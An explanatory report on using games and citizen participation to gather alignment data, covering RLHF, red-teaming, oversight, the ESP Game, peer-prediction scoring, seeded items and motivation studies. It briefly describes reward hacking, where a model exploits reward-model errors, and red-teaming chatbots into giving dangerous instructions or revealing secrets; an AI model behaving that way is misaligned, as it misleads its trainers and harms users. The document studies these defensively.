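# Gamified citizen participation as a source of alignment training data and oversight

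## What players could supply: demonstrations, attacks, judgments and oversight

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial-intelligence systems act as people intend. Much of it relies on records of human behaviour, such as answers people wrote, choices they made between two answers, and failures they deliberately provoked in AI systems. AI developers usually pay contractors for these records. Another possible source is gamified citizen participation, in which members of the public produce the material, mostly without pay, while playing a game or doing a task with points and levels. Volunteers have folded proteins in the puzzle game Foldit and sorted galaxies this way for years. Alignment has its own requirements, however, which differ considerably between stages of training.

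### How human data trains a model

Pretraining on huge quantities of writing teaches a large language model to continue a passage, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. The best-known method for teaching it to do that comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. At OpenAI, they hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and turned the company's GPT-3 model into InstructGPT, a more obedient version.

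They began with demonstrations, which are records of a person doing a task that a model learns to imitate. Contractors wrote the answers they thought a good assistant should give to about 13,000 prompts (the text a user types in), and training adjusted GPT-3 to make such answers more probable. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this stage as imitation of an expert, with no reward signal. A model trained this way can learn the expert's mistakes along with the skill.

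Demonstrations can be recorded gameplay as well as text. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google agent that acts inside video games. Its developers took recordings of contracted players, found moments when a player had completed a goal, and turned those moments into practice tasks for the agent. Most of the other tasks came from people who explored a game and proposed things to do in it.

In the next stage of the InstructGPT recipe, people compared answers instead of writing them. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Qualities such as tone or politeness also have no single correct version to copy. A preference judgment is a person's choice of the best of two or more outputs. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt at a time, and a ranking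 of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

Those comparisons trained a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The usual way to fit it assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A gap of one gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a gap of two gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made as closely as possible. Adding ten to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

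In the last stage, the developers used the reward model to train the main model. InstructGPT generated answers to prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The developers also penalised InstructGPT for drifting too far from the version trained on demonstrations, because the reward model only approximates human judgment and a model optimised hard against it learns to exploit its errors. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking and say it typically produces repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but that people dislike.

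Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had mostly learned the preferences of their labellers and researchers, a specific group that did not represent humanity. Even within that group, two labellers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. New labellers who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much, but this is only partly reassuring because they came from the same two vendors.

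Four years later, developers still use this pipeline but rely less on people. Where a program can check the result, as with mathematics or code, the check can serve as the reward, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that developers often skip preference tuning for such tasks. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model whose developers used automatic checks wherever a task allowed them and a learned reward model for the rest.

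### Attacks, and oversight of a system in use

Demonstrations and preference judgments cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. Red-teamers look for others by trying to make an AI system fail, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions or revealing a password it was told to keep secret. Developers can pair a successful attack with a better response and train on the pair, and they can keep the attack as a test for later versions. Someone also has to decide whether an attack succeeded, which is easy if the chatbot revealed a password but harder if it may have given "harmful advice", because two honest judges may disagree about what counts as harmful.

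The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. It can vary greatly depending on what counts as an attempt. If 100 players send ten messages each and 50 of the players succeed exactly once, the rate is 5% when each message counts as an attempt and 50% when each player does.

Demonstrations, attacks and judgments feed training or testing, whereas oversight applies to a system in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and outputs and intervening to reduce risk. An organisation has to assign and train the overseers, who need enough understanding to notice a fault and the power to act on it. One of the paper's examples is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a particular patient. Someone who labels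 training data doesn't need the power to intervene or have to act at a particular moment. Other people's labels can override a careless one, but a fault the radiologist misses may reach the patient.

By that definition, an anonymous player who drops in for ten minutes is not an overseer. But Gaube and colleagues allow for oversight spread over many people and layers, so players could conceivably do part of the work by flagging suspect outputs for someone with the authority to act.

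Scalable oversight covers methods that let people supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two definitions of the problem. The first, from 2016, is that human oversight is in short supply, and the second, from 2022, is that the system may outperform its supervisors at most of the relevant skills. A hundred thousand players would help with a shortage of human attention, but it is much less clear what they would add if they lacked the skills needed to judge the work. The paper also found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable-oversight protocols in production.

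### Citizen science, games with a purpose and gamification

Writers use the vocabulary of public participation loosely. Citizen science is research in which members of the public do part of the work, usually unpaid. The European Citizen Science Association (ECSA) also requires a genuine scientific outcome, such as new knowledge or a conservation measure, in a definition reproduced on the University of Zurich's *Citizen Science* page. But ECSA's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)* advise each project to define the term for its own purposes. Citizen science need not involve a game. In Galaxy Zoo, a standard example, volunteers classify galaxies from telescope images.

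A game with a purpose produces useful data as a by-product of play. The ESP Game, described below, is the model for the type. Gamification means adding points, levels, leaderboards or similar elements to a task that is not a game. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CommonsenseQA 2.0, a question-answering dataset whose makers added scoring, competition and progression to the work of contributing. A rough test is that people could still play a game with a purpose if it collected no data, whereas a gamified task without its points would be a chore.

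Citizen science, games with a purpose and gamification overlap. Borderlands Science, a tile puzzle inside the commercial action game Borderlands 3, is both citizen science and a game with a purpose because its tiles represent genetic data that scientists need sorted. *When gamers become part of the AI supply chain*, an article from McGill University's Delve, classifies it as gamification.

### The ESP Game

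Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish of Carnegie Mellon University wanted labels for the images on the web, which computer vision could not then provide. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004) describes their solution, a game that pairs strangers at random over the internet and shows both the same picture. The partners cannot communicate. Each types words, and when both have typed the same word, they score points and move to the next picture. They have two and a half minutes to agree on as many pictures as they can, and they earn a large bonus for reaching fifteen.

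Players only have to type the same word as their partner; they aren't asked to describe the picture. But the picture is all they have in common, so the easiest way to match is to type something about it, and the word they agree on becomes a label. That word is then "taboo" for later pairs who see the same picture, which pushes them towards more specific words. When pairs keep passing on a picture, the game retires it. A lone visitor can play against the recorded moves of an earlier player, and a designer worried about collusion can require several pairs to agree before a label counts.

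In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. In one check of the labels' quality, Von Ahn and Dabbish asked 15 people who had not played during the trial to describe each of 20 images in six words. For every image, the three most common words were already among the game's labels. In another check, 15 other people looked at six labels per image. On average, they judged that they would use 5.1 of the six in a description and that only 0.1 had nothing to do with the picture. The sample was small, and the game's designers drew it from images that already had more than five labels.

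Expected contribution, a measure from 2008, estimates how many problems an average player will solve in a game of this sort. It equals throughput, the average number of problems solved per hour of play, multiplied by average lifetime play, the total time an average player spends on the game. The published ESP figures were 233 labels an hour and 91 minutes, so the expected contribution is 233 × 91/60, or about 353 labels per player.

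That estimate is probably too high. The 2004 study measured 3.89 labels a minute for a pair of players, or the same 233 an hour. Splitting the credit between them gives about 177 labels per player. Games against a recorded partner need only one live player, which would raise the figure. By July 2008, about 200,000 players had contributed more than 50 million labels, or roughly 250 each, which falls between the two estimates. Neither figure measures how informative the labels are, and Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic argue in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that the rules encourage obvious ones.

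### Answers that can be tested, and answers that cannot

Much of the work that alignment requires of people can't be checked at a glance, the way anyone can check whether "dog" fits a photograph. In their 2011 textbook *Human Computation*, Law and von Ahn separate questions with an objective answer from questions whose answer lies in the shared beliefs of the people asked. They also observe that an objective answer may be out of practical reach. A game's designer has very different tools in each of these three situations.

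Some tasks have a testable result, such as whether code runs or whether a chatbot revealed a password. For these tasks, a game can award points for actual success.

Other tasks have a correct answer that is expensive to check. Law and von Ahn give the example of a cancer diagnosis. A biopsy would settle it, but biopsies are expensive and sometimes impossible, so several doctors pool their opinions instead. Checking a long AI-written report for factual errors is another such task. The designer can pay to find the correct answers for a few items, hide those items among the rest, and weight each player's other answers by how reliably they answer the hidden ones.

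Other tasks ask what people value, and these have no outside answer. Law and von Ahn give the example of judging whether a website is pornographic. Mothers may be stricter than college students, so the answer depends on who is asked. Moral questions may not even have a consensus to find, and a seeded item would mostly measure whether the player agrees with the designer.

Preference judgments mix all of these. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined part of a widely used set of human choices between chatbot answers. Some labels were mistakes. In one case, a user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the labeller picked the reply about board games. But where Yeh and colleagues' own annotators disagreed, they traced most of the disagreement to varying thresholds (37%), different criteria (29%) and the subjectivity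 of the question (28%). In other cases, both answers were harmful or wrong and the labeller had no way to reject the pair. A majority vote treats all of this as noise, though much of it is real difference of opinion.

Automatic checks now handle many of the testable tasks. Developers therefore need people most for tasks where a game has the least basis for scoring their work.

### Why use players at all?

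The main attraction of games is scale. The ESP Game drew over 13,000 unpaid people in four months, compared with OpenAI's 40 or so paid contractors. Players need no wages, but somebody has to build a game worth playing, which machine-learning researchers seldom know how to do. Santy and colleagues argue that people who enjoy an activity give better data than people who do it for money, some of whom now hand their tasks to a language model. They also concede that they know of no lasting game-based data collection in machine learning. The saving on wages also matters less than it once did, because Liu and colleagues report that AI-generated preference labels can match human ones for training on summarisation and dialogue, at far lower cost.

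One reason for doubt is that players may lose motivation. Santy and colleagues warn that rewards can crowd out the interest that brought people in, and interest is easily lost even without rewards. In Borderlands Science, according to Delve, targets that were too easy drove players away even more than targets that were too hard.

Players' skills and backgrounds also matter. Tastes in games vary between people and cultures, so any one game will over-represent some groups. This imbalance may leave the players without the skill to answer questions that are hard to test, and it directly biases their answers to questions about values.

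The most fundamental doubt is about validity. In *Exploring Data Quality in Games With a Purpose*, Prestopnik, Crowston and Wang examined the concern that people who come for the play give poorer data than people who come for the science. But even diligent players pursue a proxy score, which the game rewards in place of the quality researchers want. ESP players tried to match each other's answers, and a match made a good label only because the picture was all they shared. A game about moral choices or dangerous advice would need a similarly lucky link between points and truth, and it is not obvious where a designer would find one.

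## How a game can score answers that nobody can check directly

Even without knowing the correct answer to every item, a designer can award points by comparing a player's answers with another player's, with forecasts of what everyone will say, or with the known answers to a few items hidden among the rest. Each method rewards a different strategy.

### Agreement with a partner

The ESP Game, in which two players score by typing the same word, is an example of output agreement. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) sets out when honesty is the best reply to an honest partner under such a rule, for questions with two possible answers. A player who privately thinks "yes" must expect the partner to be more likely to think "yes" than "no", and a player who thinks "no" must expect the reverse. If both conditions hold, honest answers from both players form an equilibrium, meaning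 that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

People with unusual knowledge often fail to meet the condition. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a player who recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx. The player's partner probably won't, so the player does better to type "lynx". Lehmann describes output agreement as a disguised guessing game about majority opinion, and cites a proof by Waggoner and Chen that it can elicit common knowledge at best. In an alignment game, a player who noticed a subtle mistake in a chatbot's answer would lose out if most players missed it.

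Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, modelled a player's turn as two decisions. The player first chooses how hard to think, which determines whether they draw on only the most common words that fit the picture or on all the words that fit. The player then chooses the order in which to type them. Because the ESP Game gives the same points for any match and sets a time limit, Jain and Parkes assumed that players want to match as early as possible.

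Under that assumption, they proved that low effort, with the most common words first, is an equilibrium unless all words are equally common. Low effort is the best reply even to a partner who thinks hard, because two people's lists are most likely to overlap on common words. The result doesn't depend on laziness, since the model includes no penalty for effort. "Building" and "Victorian house" may both describe a picture correctly, but a partner is more likely to have listed "building".

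Data from Google's version of the game fit this account. Weber and colleagues built a bot that guessed a label from the taboo words alone, without seeing the picture. Jain and Parkes report that it matched human players 81% of the time on images with at least one taboo word. Many later labels were evidently predictable from earlier ones, as when players added "man" to a picture already labeled "guy".

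A different scoring rule could change this. Jain and Parkes also considered players who care only about matching on the rarest word they can, not about how quickly they match. For them, typing the most common words first is always a mistake, and typing the rarest first is an equilibrium. A player loses nothing by trying "Victorian house" before "building" if there is time for both. High effort can also be an equilibrium, for instance if each step to a rarer word adds a fixed number of points and word frequencies follow the usual pattern of English.

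Scoring labels is difficult in practice because the designer doesn't know in advance which words fit a picture. Jain and Parkes suggest awarding provisional points and correcting them as more people play. Google gave more points for more descriptive labels, but Weber and colleagues thought the differences were too small. Removing the time limit is also awkward because it helps make the game exciting.

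### Predicting what other people will say

Players can also agree without looking at the item at all. *Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, reports an online experiment that tested whether people would do this. In it, 1,988 paid workers played 861 games. In the game's story, children visit a house on Halloween and each secretly receives one of two kinds of candy. They don't know which type of house it is, but a child who gets gummy bears has reason to think the others did too. A clown then asks each child which candy they have and pays them according to how their claim compares with other children's claims.

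In one version with three players, a player earned $1.50 for matching another player and $0.10 for a mismatch. Honest players could expect to earn $0.98 on average, while a group that always claimed the same candy would earn $1.50 each. The players could not talk to each other and saw only a summary of earlier claims. By the end of 20 rounds, players in 36% of the games had settled on all claiming gummy bears, and players in fewer than 4% had settled on honesty.

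Gao and colleagues also paid some people a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds of them told the truth throughout. The comparison somewhat favors flat pay, because these people played alone and telling the truth took no effort. More elaborate payment rules for groups of four made collusion harder or less profitable and largely prevented it, but the players didn't settle on honesty in any of those games.

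The clown's payments are a simple case of peer prediction, which scores a report by how well it predicts other people's reports. In the original version, published by Miller and colleagues in 2005, the designer knows the odds in advance and updates them using a player's report. In the Halloween game, the chance that another player has M&M's is 45% before anyone looks. It rises to 59% for a player who holds M&M's and falls to 34% for one who holds gummy bears. The designer turns each player's claim into the matching forecast and scores that forecast against another player's claim. If the others are honest, a player who makes a false claim is scored on the wrong forecast and loses money on average. But designers rarely know such odds outside an experiment.

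Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes that requirement by asking everyone two questions: what is your answer, and what share of people will give each answer? One part of the score rewards accurate forecasts. The other part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

information score = log(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

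Suppose 10% of players answer "Iberian lynx" and the geometric mean of the forecasts for that answer was 3%. With natural logarithms, each of them scores log(10/3), or about 1.2. If the other 90% answer "lynx" and the mean forecast for that was 97%, they each score about −0.07. The more specific answer scores higher, so the expert no longer has a reason to hide what they know.

Honest answers have a higher expected score under this rule because people reasonably treat their own view as evidence about what others think. Those who hold a view therefore expect it to be more common than other people do. The average forecast combines the forecasts of both groups, so each person should expect their true answer to be more common than the average forecast.

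The proof assumes many respondents who start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. Honesty is also one equilibrium among several, and some of the others reward respondents at least as well. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 scoring mechanisms of this general kind and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful.

One problem is that most experiments on the truth serum never explained the scoring and simply told people that honesty would pay best. Weaver and Prelec asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Paying people for each name they said they recognised led them to claim more of the invented names, and the assurance that honesty would pay best almost cancelled this out. But that assurance would presumably have worked with any scoring rule. In another experiment, they gave no assurance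 and only showed people their scores after each question, much as a game would. Claims to recognise invented names fell as the survey went on, which Lehmann counts as weak evidence for the mechanism itself.

Lehmann is more hopeful about a trial by Karger and colleagues, in which 1,284 people made forecasts. Some earned more for coming close to the predictions of a separate team of expert forecasters. This group was about as accurate as people scored against the real outcomes, and significantly more accurate than people with no incentive. But the experts had been scored against the truth, so comparing players with them was closer to using an answer key than to having ordinary players judge each other.

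Another obstacle is that players can often coordinate on something easy to observe. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students who grade each other's essays. The students could agree by basing their grades on length, formatting and grammatical errors. If such cues exist and the designer doesn't know the odds in advance, no rule based only on players' reports can guarantee that careful, honest evaluation is the equilibrium that gives players the highest reward. This is a serious problem for judging chatbot answers, whose length and formatting are just as easy to see.

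### Seeded items

The same paper's remedy is to obtain trusted evaluations of a few items. Players earn points for agreeing with those evaluations and a fixed amount for every other item. Suppose careful reading raises a player's chance of agreement from 50% to 90%, agreement earns 100 points, and the designer checks one item in ten. Careful reading adds an average of 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4 points per item, regardless of what other players do. Gao and colleagues proved that this simple scheme needs fewer checks than the schemes they examined that combine checks with peer prediction.

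Seeded items apply this idea with answers prepared in advance. The makers of GameLabel-10K, a set of players' preferences between images, also used them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives two requirements for seeded items in preference data, which are that their answers should be nearly certain and that they should look like the other items. An experiment with 90 paid annotators compared realistic seeded comparisons with obvious attention checks, such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who passed the realistic items did better on the remaining questions than those who failed them, and the difference was larger than for the obvious checks.

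Liu and colleagues also show why a handful of seeded items is not enough, and recommend using between a few tens and a hundred. If annotators earn a bonus for passing a test, they can save effort by staying just above the pass mark. As seeded items are added, reliability therefore improves much more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest.

To find that many cheaply, they used a reward model to pick the comparisons it was most certain about. For the 10% of comparisons with the highest certainty, the model's prediction matched the human label more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets they tried. But these comparisons are easy almost by definition, so they are better for catching inattention than for measuring judgment on hard cases.

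### Gamified Adversarial Prompting

Yadav, Tomar and colleagues built a game around seeded items in *Gamified crowd-sourcing of high-quality data for visual fine-tuning* (2024). The game, Gamified Adversarial Prompting (GAP), runs inside the messaging app Telegram. It is meant to find questions about pictures that an AI model answers wrongly, so that developers can train the model on the right answers. The model was MiniCPM-Llama3-V-2.5-8B, a fairly small system that takes images and text.

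A session has ten images, with up to 120 seconds for each. The player asks a question that they think the model will get wrong, then marks the reply correct or wrong. They can keep asking about the same image until they mark a reply wrong or time runs out. Five of the images are ordinary, and nobody knows in advance whether the model's replies about them are right. The other five are seeded. They come from an initial set of 1,000 simple pictures, with at most two objects each, which the model had described completely and without error. When a player asks about a seeded image, the system sometimes instructs the model to include a small mistake in its reply.

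Players earn 20 points for each seeded image on which they catch a wrong answer, and nothing on ordinary images. The rules state no penalty for marking a correct answer wrong, but doing so ends play on that image, so the player loses any chance to catch a planted mistake in a later reply. If the system alters half the replies, a player who rejects every first reply will collect only about half the available points. Players who can't tell seeded images from ordinary ones have good reason to be equally careful with both.

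#### The formula

The developers then need to know how far to trust a player who marks a reply about an ordinary image wrong. They estimate this from the seeded images. Let *a* be the share of seeded replies that the system altered, *t* the chance that the player flags an altered reply, and *f* the chance that the player flags an unaltered one. Out of all seeded replies, a fraction *t* × *a* are altered and flagged, and a fraction *f* × (1 − *a*) are unaltered and flagged. Bayes' rule divides the first by the total:

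P(wrong | flagged) = (t × a) / (t × a + f × (1 − a))

This treats every altered reply as wrong and every unaltered one as right, a reasonable approximation for simple pictures that staff have reviewed. Yadav and colleagues also assume the probability is the same on ordinary images. They update the estimate with each seeded reply and keep a player's flagged question if the estimate exceeds 0.8.

The second assumption is much less safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system alters half the seeded replies, and a player flags 90% of wrong replies and 10% of right ones. The formula gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90, well above the threshold. But if the model errs on only 20% of ordinary images, the true figure is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, so nearly a third of the "errors" this player reports would be correct replies. The model would have to err on about 31% of ordinary images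 for the true figure to reach 0.8.

The player may also be less accurate on ordinary images, which are more complicated. If the player flags only 80% of wrong replies on these images and also flags 20% of right ones, the true figure falls to 0.50. But players are trying to ask hard questions, and if the model gets more than half of them wrong, the formula will give too low a figure for a player who is equally accurate on both kinds of image.

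Yadav and colleagues also worry that players might learn, perhaps unconsciously, to tell which images are seeded and then enter anything on the rest. The two sets looked different at first, since a typical seeded picture showed one or two plainly lit objects and the other set had crowded scenes. The developers say that manual checks over time found no sign of the problem. They also move an unseeded image into the seeded set once players have supplied more than ten useful questions about it and the model has trained on them, which makes the sets more alike.

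#### What the game produced

More than 50,000 people joined within a few weeks, attracted by $150 cash prizes and the prospect of cryptocurrency as well as the fun of playing. About 70% of accounts were inactive in a given week, and Yadav and colleagues think these probably included bots set up to collect the cryptocurrency.

About 35% of players scored between 90% and 100% accuracy on seeded images, and about 26% scored between 0% and 10%. Yadav and colleagues read this split as a sign of well-balanced difficulty. It could also partly result from players flagging few seeded replies, because a player who has flagged only one can score only 0% or 100%.

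The developers sampled 3,683 question-and-image pairs from the questions that passed the threshold, using 2,683 for training and 1,000 for testing. Players supplied the questions, in-house staff wrote the answers, and another AI model polished those answers. GPT-4 then graded models' replies to the test questions from 0 to 1. Training raised MiniCPM's average from 0.147 to 0.477, although one passage of the paper gives the trained score as 0.447, which fits the gain of 0.300 stated beside it. GPT-4V, a much larger model, scored 0.637 without this training.

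MiniCPM's low starting score is good evidence that the game found real weaknesses, because the model should have scored far higher than 0.147 before training if most of the flags had been false alarms. There is less evidence that the training improved the model in general. On ten other benchmarks, it improved on six and got worse on four, mostly by small amounts. The largest percentage drop was on LLaVA Bench, from 87.9 to 82.2. Yadav and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same number of ordinary questions, so it is unclear how much the adversarial play added. Five of the six authors work for Fraction AI, the company that runs the game, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

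### Why seeding fails for questions of value

Yadav and colleagues say that their method suits objective, verifiable information better than subjective preferences. The planted mistakes work because everyone can agree that a picture shows two dogs, not three. A designer can't plant a mistake that way in an answer about whether a chatbot should write a joke about religion.

Seeded items need near-certain answers. Liu and colleagues point out that if people split evenly on an item, a designer can't use it to tell a thoughtful choice from a random one. The designer could use only items on which nearly everyone agrees, such as a choice between a polite reply and an abusive one. These would catch players who click at random, but passing them reveals very little about how someone will approach a contested question.

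Seeding the contested questions would be worse. Suppose 70% of the public favours one answer and the designer treats it as correct. Players who sincerely hold the minority view then lose points, and those who want points learn to give the majority's answer. If the game also gives less weight to players who fail seeded items, the minority's votes will count for less on every other question too. The data would show more agreement than exists, and the designer might well take that agreement as a sign of quality.

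The truth serum avoids this problem because it needs no answer key. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Surprising Popularity* suggests that the method could apply to almost any topic, including the morality of abortion. It might encourage people to state their real opinions on such questions. But treating a surprisingly common answer as more likely to be right assumes that the people who gave it know something the others don't. A moral view can also be surprisingly common because the people who hold it usually keep quiet about it.

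In the Halloween experiment, most people told the truth when their answers had no effect on their pay. For questions of value, the best design may therefore be to award the same points for any answer, although the points then give players no reason to think hard.

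## Experiments on points, prizes and motivation

Some people will think hard about a task even when doing so earns them no extra points, because they enjoy it or care about the result. Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when people do something because it interests them, and extrinsic when they do it for an outside reward. A reward can change how much people contribute, how good their contributions are, and whether they stay. Most experiments measure only one or two of these, and a reward that improves one may not improve the others.

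### What happens to interest after a reward

In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published an experiment with 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later they put the pens out during free play and offered no reward. Children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had been surprised. Santy and colleagues note that judges also rated the drawings by children who had been promised a certificate slightly lower in quality.

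Psychologists call this loss of interest the overjustification effect and explain it in two main ways. According to self-perception theory, people work out their own motives partly by observing what they do, so a child who drew for a certificate may conclude that certificates are the reason to draw. Self-determination theory starts from three psychological needs: autonomy (acting by choice), competence, and relatedness (connection with other people). In this theory, a reward that feels like control threatens autonomy. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) traces the theory to a 1971 paper by Edward Deci. Earlier theories, which explained behaviour by external reinforcement, struggled to account for play and curiosity.

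Self-determination theory predicts different effects for points in a game, depending on whether they work like a wage, which people may find controlling, or like praise, which tells them they are doing well.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. Their main measure was "free-choice" motivation, meaning how much people did the activity when they no longer had to. They reported effects as *d*, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups divided by the standard deviation. The effect was −0.40 for rewards for taking part, −0.36 for completing a task and −0.28 for doing well. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.40 puts the average rewarded person below about 66% of the unrewarded group. Self-reported interest fell less, by 0.15 with rewards for taking part and 0.17 with rewards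 for completion. Positive feedback increased free-choice motivation.

Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) interpreted much the same literature differently in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, which separated interesting tasks from dull ones. On interesting tasks, rewards reduced intrinsic motivation when they were tangible, expected and only loosely tied to performance. On dull tasks, rewards increased free-choice motivation.

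This distinction matters for AI data. Someone paid to draw boxes around cars probably had little interest in the job to begin with, so payment can't reduce it much. Volunteers who already love a puzzle game have more interest to lose if its owner introduces cash prizes. However, these experiments mostly measured interest after the reward had ended. A game can keep awarding points for as long as it runs, so the findings may apply better to a contest whose prize money runs out.

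### What rewards do to the work itself

Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, studied performance rather than later interest. They combined 183 samples from schools, workplaces and physical activities, covering 212,468 people. After correction for unreliable measures, intrinsic motivation correlated with performance at 0.26 overall, at 0.35 where studies measured quality and at 0.26 where they measured quantity.

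They then added results from an earlier meta-analysis of financial incentives and estimated the contribution of each kind of motivation while holding the other constant:

| Outcome | Weight on intrinsic motivation | Weight on incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Quality | 0.35 | 0.06 |

A weight of 0.35 means that a person whose intrinsic motivation is one standard deviation higher tends to perform 0.35 standard deviations better. Incentives predicted how much people did but had almost no relation to how well they did it. Intrinsic motivation and incentives together explained only 12–18% of the variation in performance.

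Intrinsic motivation predicted performance somewhat better in samples with incentives (a correlation of 0.36) than in samples without them (0.27). The correlation was 0.45 when the reward was only indirectly linked to performance, as a salary is, and 0.30 when the link was direct, as with payment per item. Cerasoli and colleagues describe the weaker correlation under direct rewards as a form of crowding out. But only eight samples had indirect incentives, and the difference does not meet their own criterion, which requires one estimate to fall outside the other's 80% credibility interval.

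They also found that average intrinsic motivation had almost no relation to whether a study offered incentives (a correlation of 0.06), but was much higher in studies with indirect incentives than in those with direct ones (0.78). This is consistent with Deci and colleagues' conclusion that the form of a reward matters. It is weaker evidence of cause than theirs, because studies with indirect incentives may also have involved different people and more interesting work.

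The main results call for the same caution because researchers usually measured intrinsic motivation instead of assigning it, and people may enjoy a task because they are good at it. About 93% of the participants were in school settings, and one study supplied more than half of the total. The results on quality come from a much smaller group of 8,926 people.

Points for each completed item directly reward quantity, so they will probably produce more items of about the same quality. This could suit attacks on a chatbot, where extra attempts may find more faults and a program can sometimes discard the failed ones. It suits preference judgments less well, because a hurried choice between two answers looks the same as a careful one.

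### Points, levels and leaderboards

Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017), in *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation*, tested game elements on a task close to data labelling. Participants in an online experiment typed tags for images, either with no game elements or with points, levels or a leaderboard. Across all four versions, the researchers also compared people who tend to act by their own choice with people who respond more to outside pressure.

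Points should make people feel more competent and more interested if they work like praise, and less interested if they work like a controlling wage. Mekler and colleagues found no significant effect in either direction for any type of person they looked at. Participants with game elements did produce more tags than the control group, especially those with levels or a leaderboard, but the quality of the tags did not improve.

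That pattern fits the meta-analysis by Cerasoli and colleagues. Mekler suggested in an earlier summary of her group's work, *Gamification Considered Harmful?* (2014), that such elements act as progress indicators. A leaderboard, for instance, shows how many tags other people have produced, which gives a participant a number to aim for without making the tagging more enjoyable. If this is right, what a leaderboard counts matters more than how it is presented, and one that counts tags will mostly increase the number of tags people produce.

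The experiment is somewhat reassuring for designers who worry about spoiling a task, but it covered only a single sitting. It did not test whether people would return the next week or what they would do after losing their place at the top.

A full game may work less well than a few game elements added to a task. *A User-Centered Approach to Gamify the Manual Creation of Training Data* (Alaghbari, Mitschick and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier trial in which 20 people played a game of drawing boxes around objects in videos. The game had levels, a progress bar and an optional leaderboard. The players liked it, but they found it increasingly repetitive and did not want to spend more time on it, and their boxes were inaccurate. The game's designer had found it hard to make the levels more difficult while keeping the labels accurate. Other labelling games are likely to share this problem,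 because the difficulty that entertains players also increases the errors in the data.

This trial had 20 players and no ungamified version for comparison, so it can't show that the game caused the inaccuracy. Many studies of gamified labelling have similar weaknesses. *Game On?*, a study by Gamboa, Niayeshnia and colleagues of game elements in the annotation of car images, points out that earlier researchers often changed the task while gamifying it or relied on qualitative feedback. If a new version adds a leaderboard and also simplifies the screen, researchers can't tell which change made people work faster.

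Alaghbari and colleagues surveyed employees at a German AI company, then built game elements into a labelling tool there. They argue that a leaderboard may put off less competitive users and that designers should find out what a particular group enjoys. This is sensible advice for an office but harder to follow in a public game, where the designer knows little about who will turn up. Their article describes the tool's design but does not test its effect on output.

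### Telling people what the work is for

A designer can also try to increase interest by explaining why the task matters. For *Breaking monotony with meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2013) hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to label medical images. The sample was 2,471 people, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India, according to Pacific Standard's *Making (Cheap, Monotonous) Online Work More Meaningful*.

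All the workers had the same labelling task. The researchers told one group that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers. They gave the other two groups no explanation, but told one of them that its work would be thrown away. The workers did not know they were in an experiment, which makes their behaviour more realistic than that of volunteers in a laboratory.

Workers who were told the medical purpose of the task were more likely to take part and labelled more images than workers given no explanation, but the quality of their labels was not significantly different. Telling workers that their labels would be discarded lowered quality and did not change quantity. Pacific Standard quotes the researchers as saying that more meaningful work also produces higher-quality output, but the experiment found a significant difference in quality only when workers were told their labels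 would be discarded.

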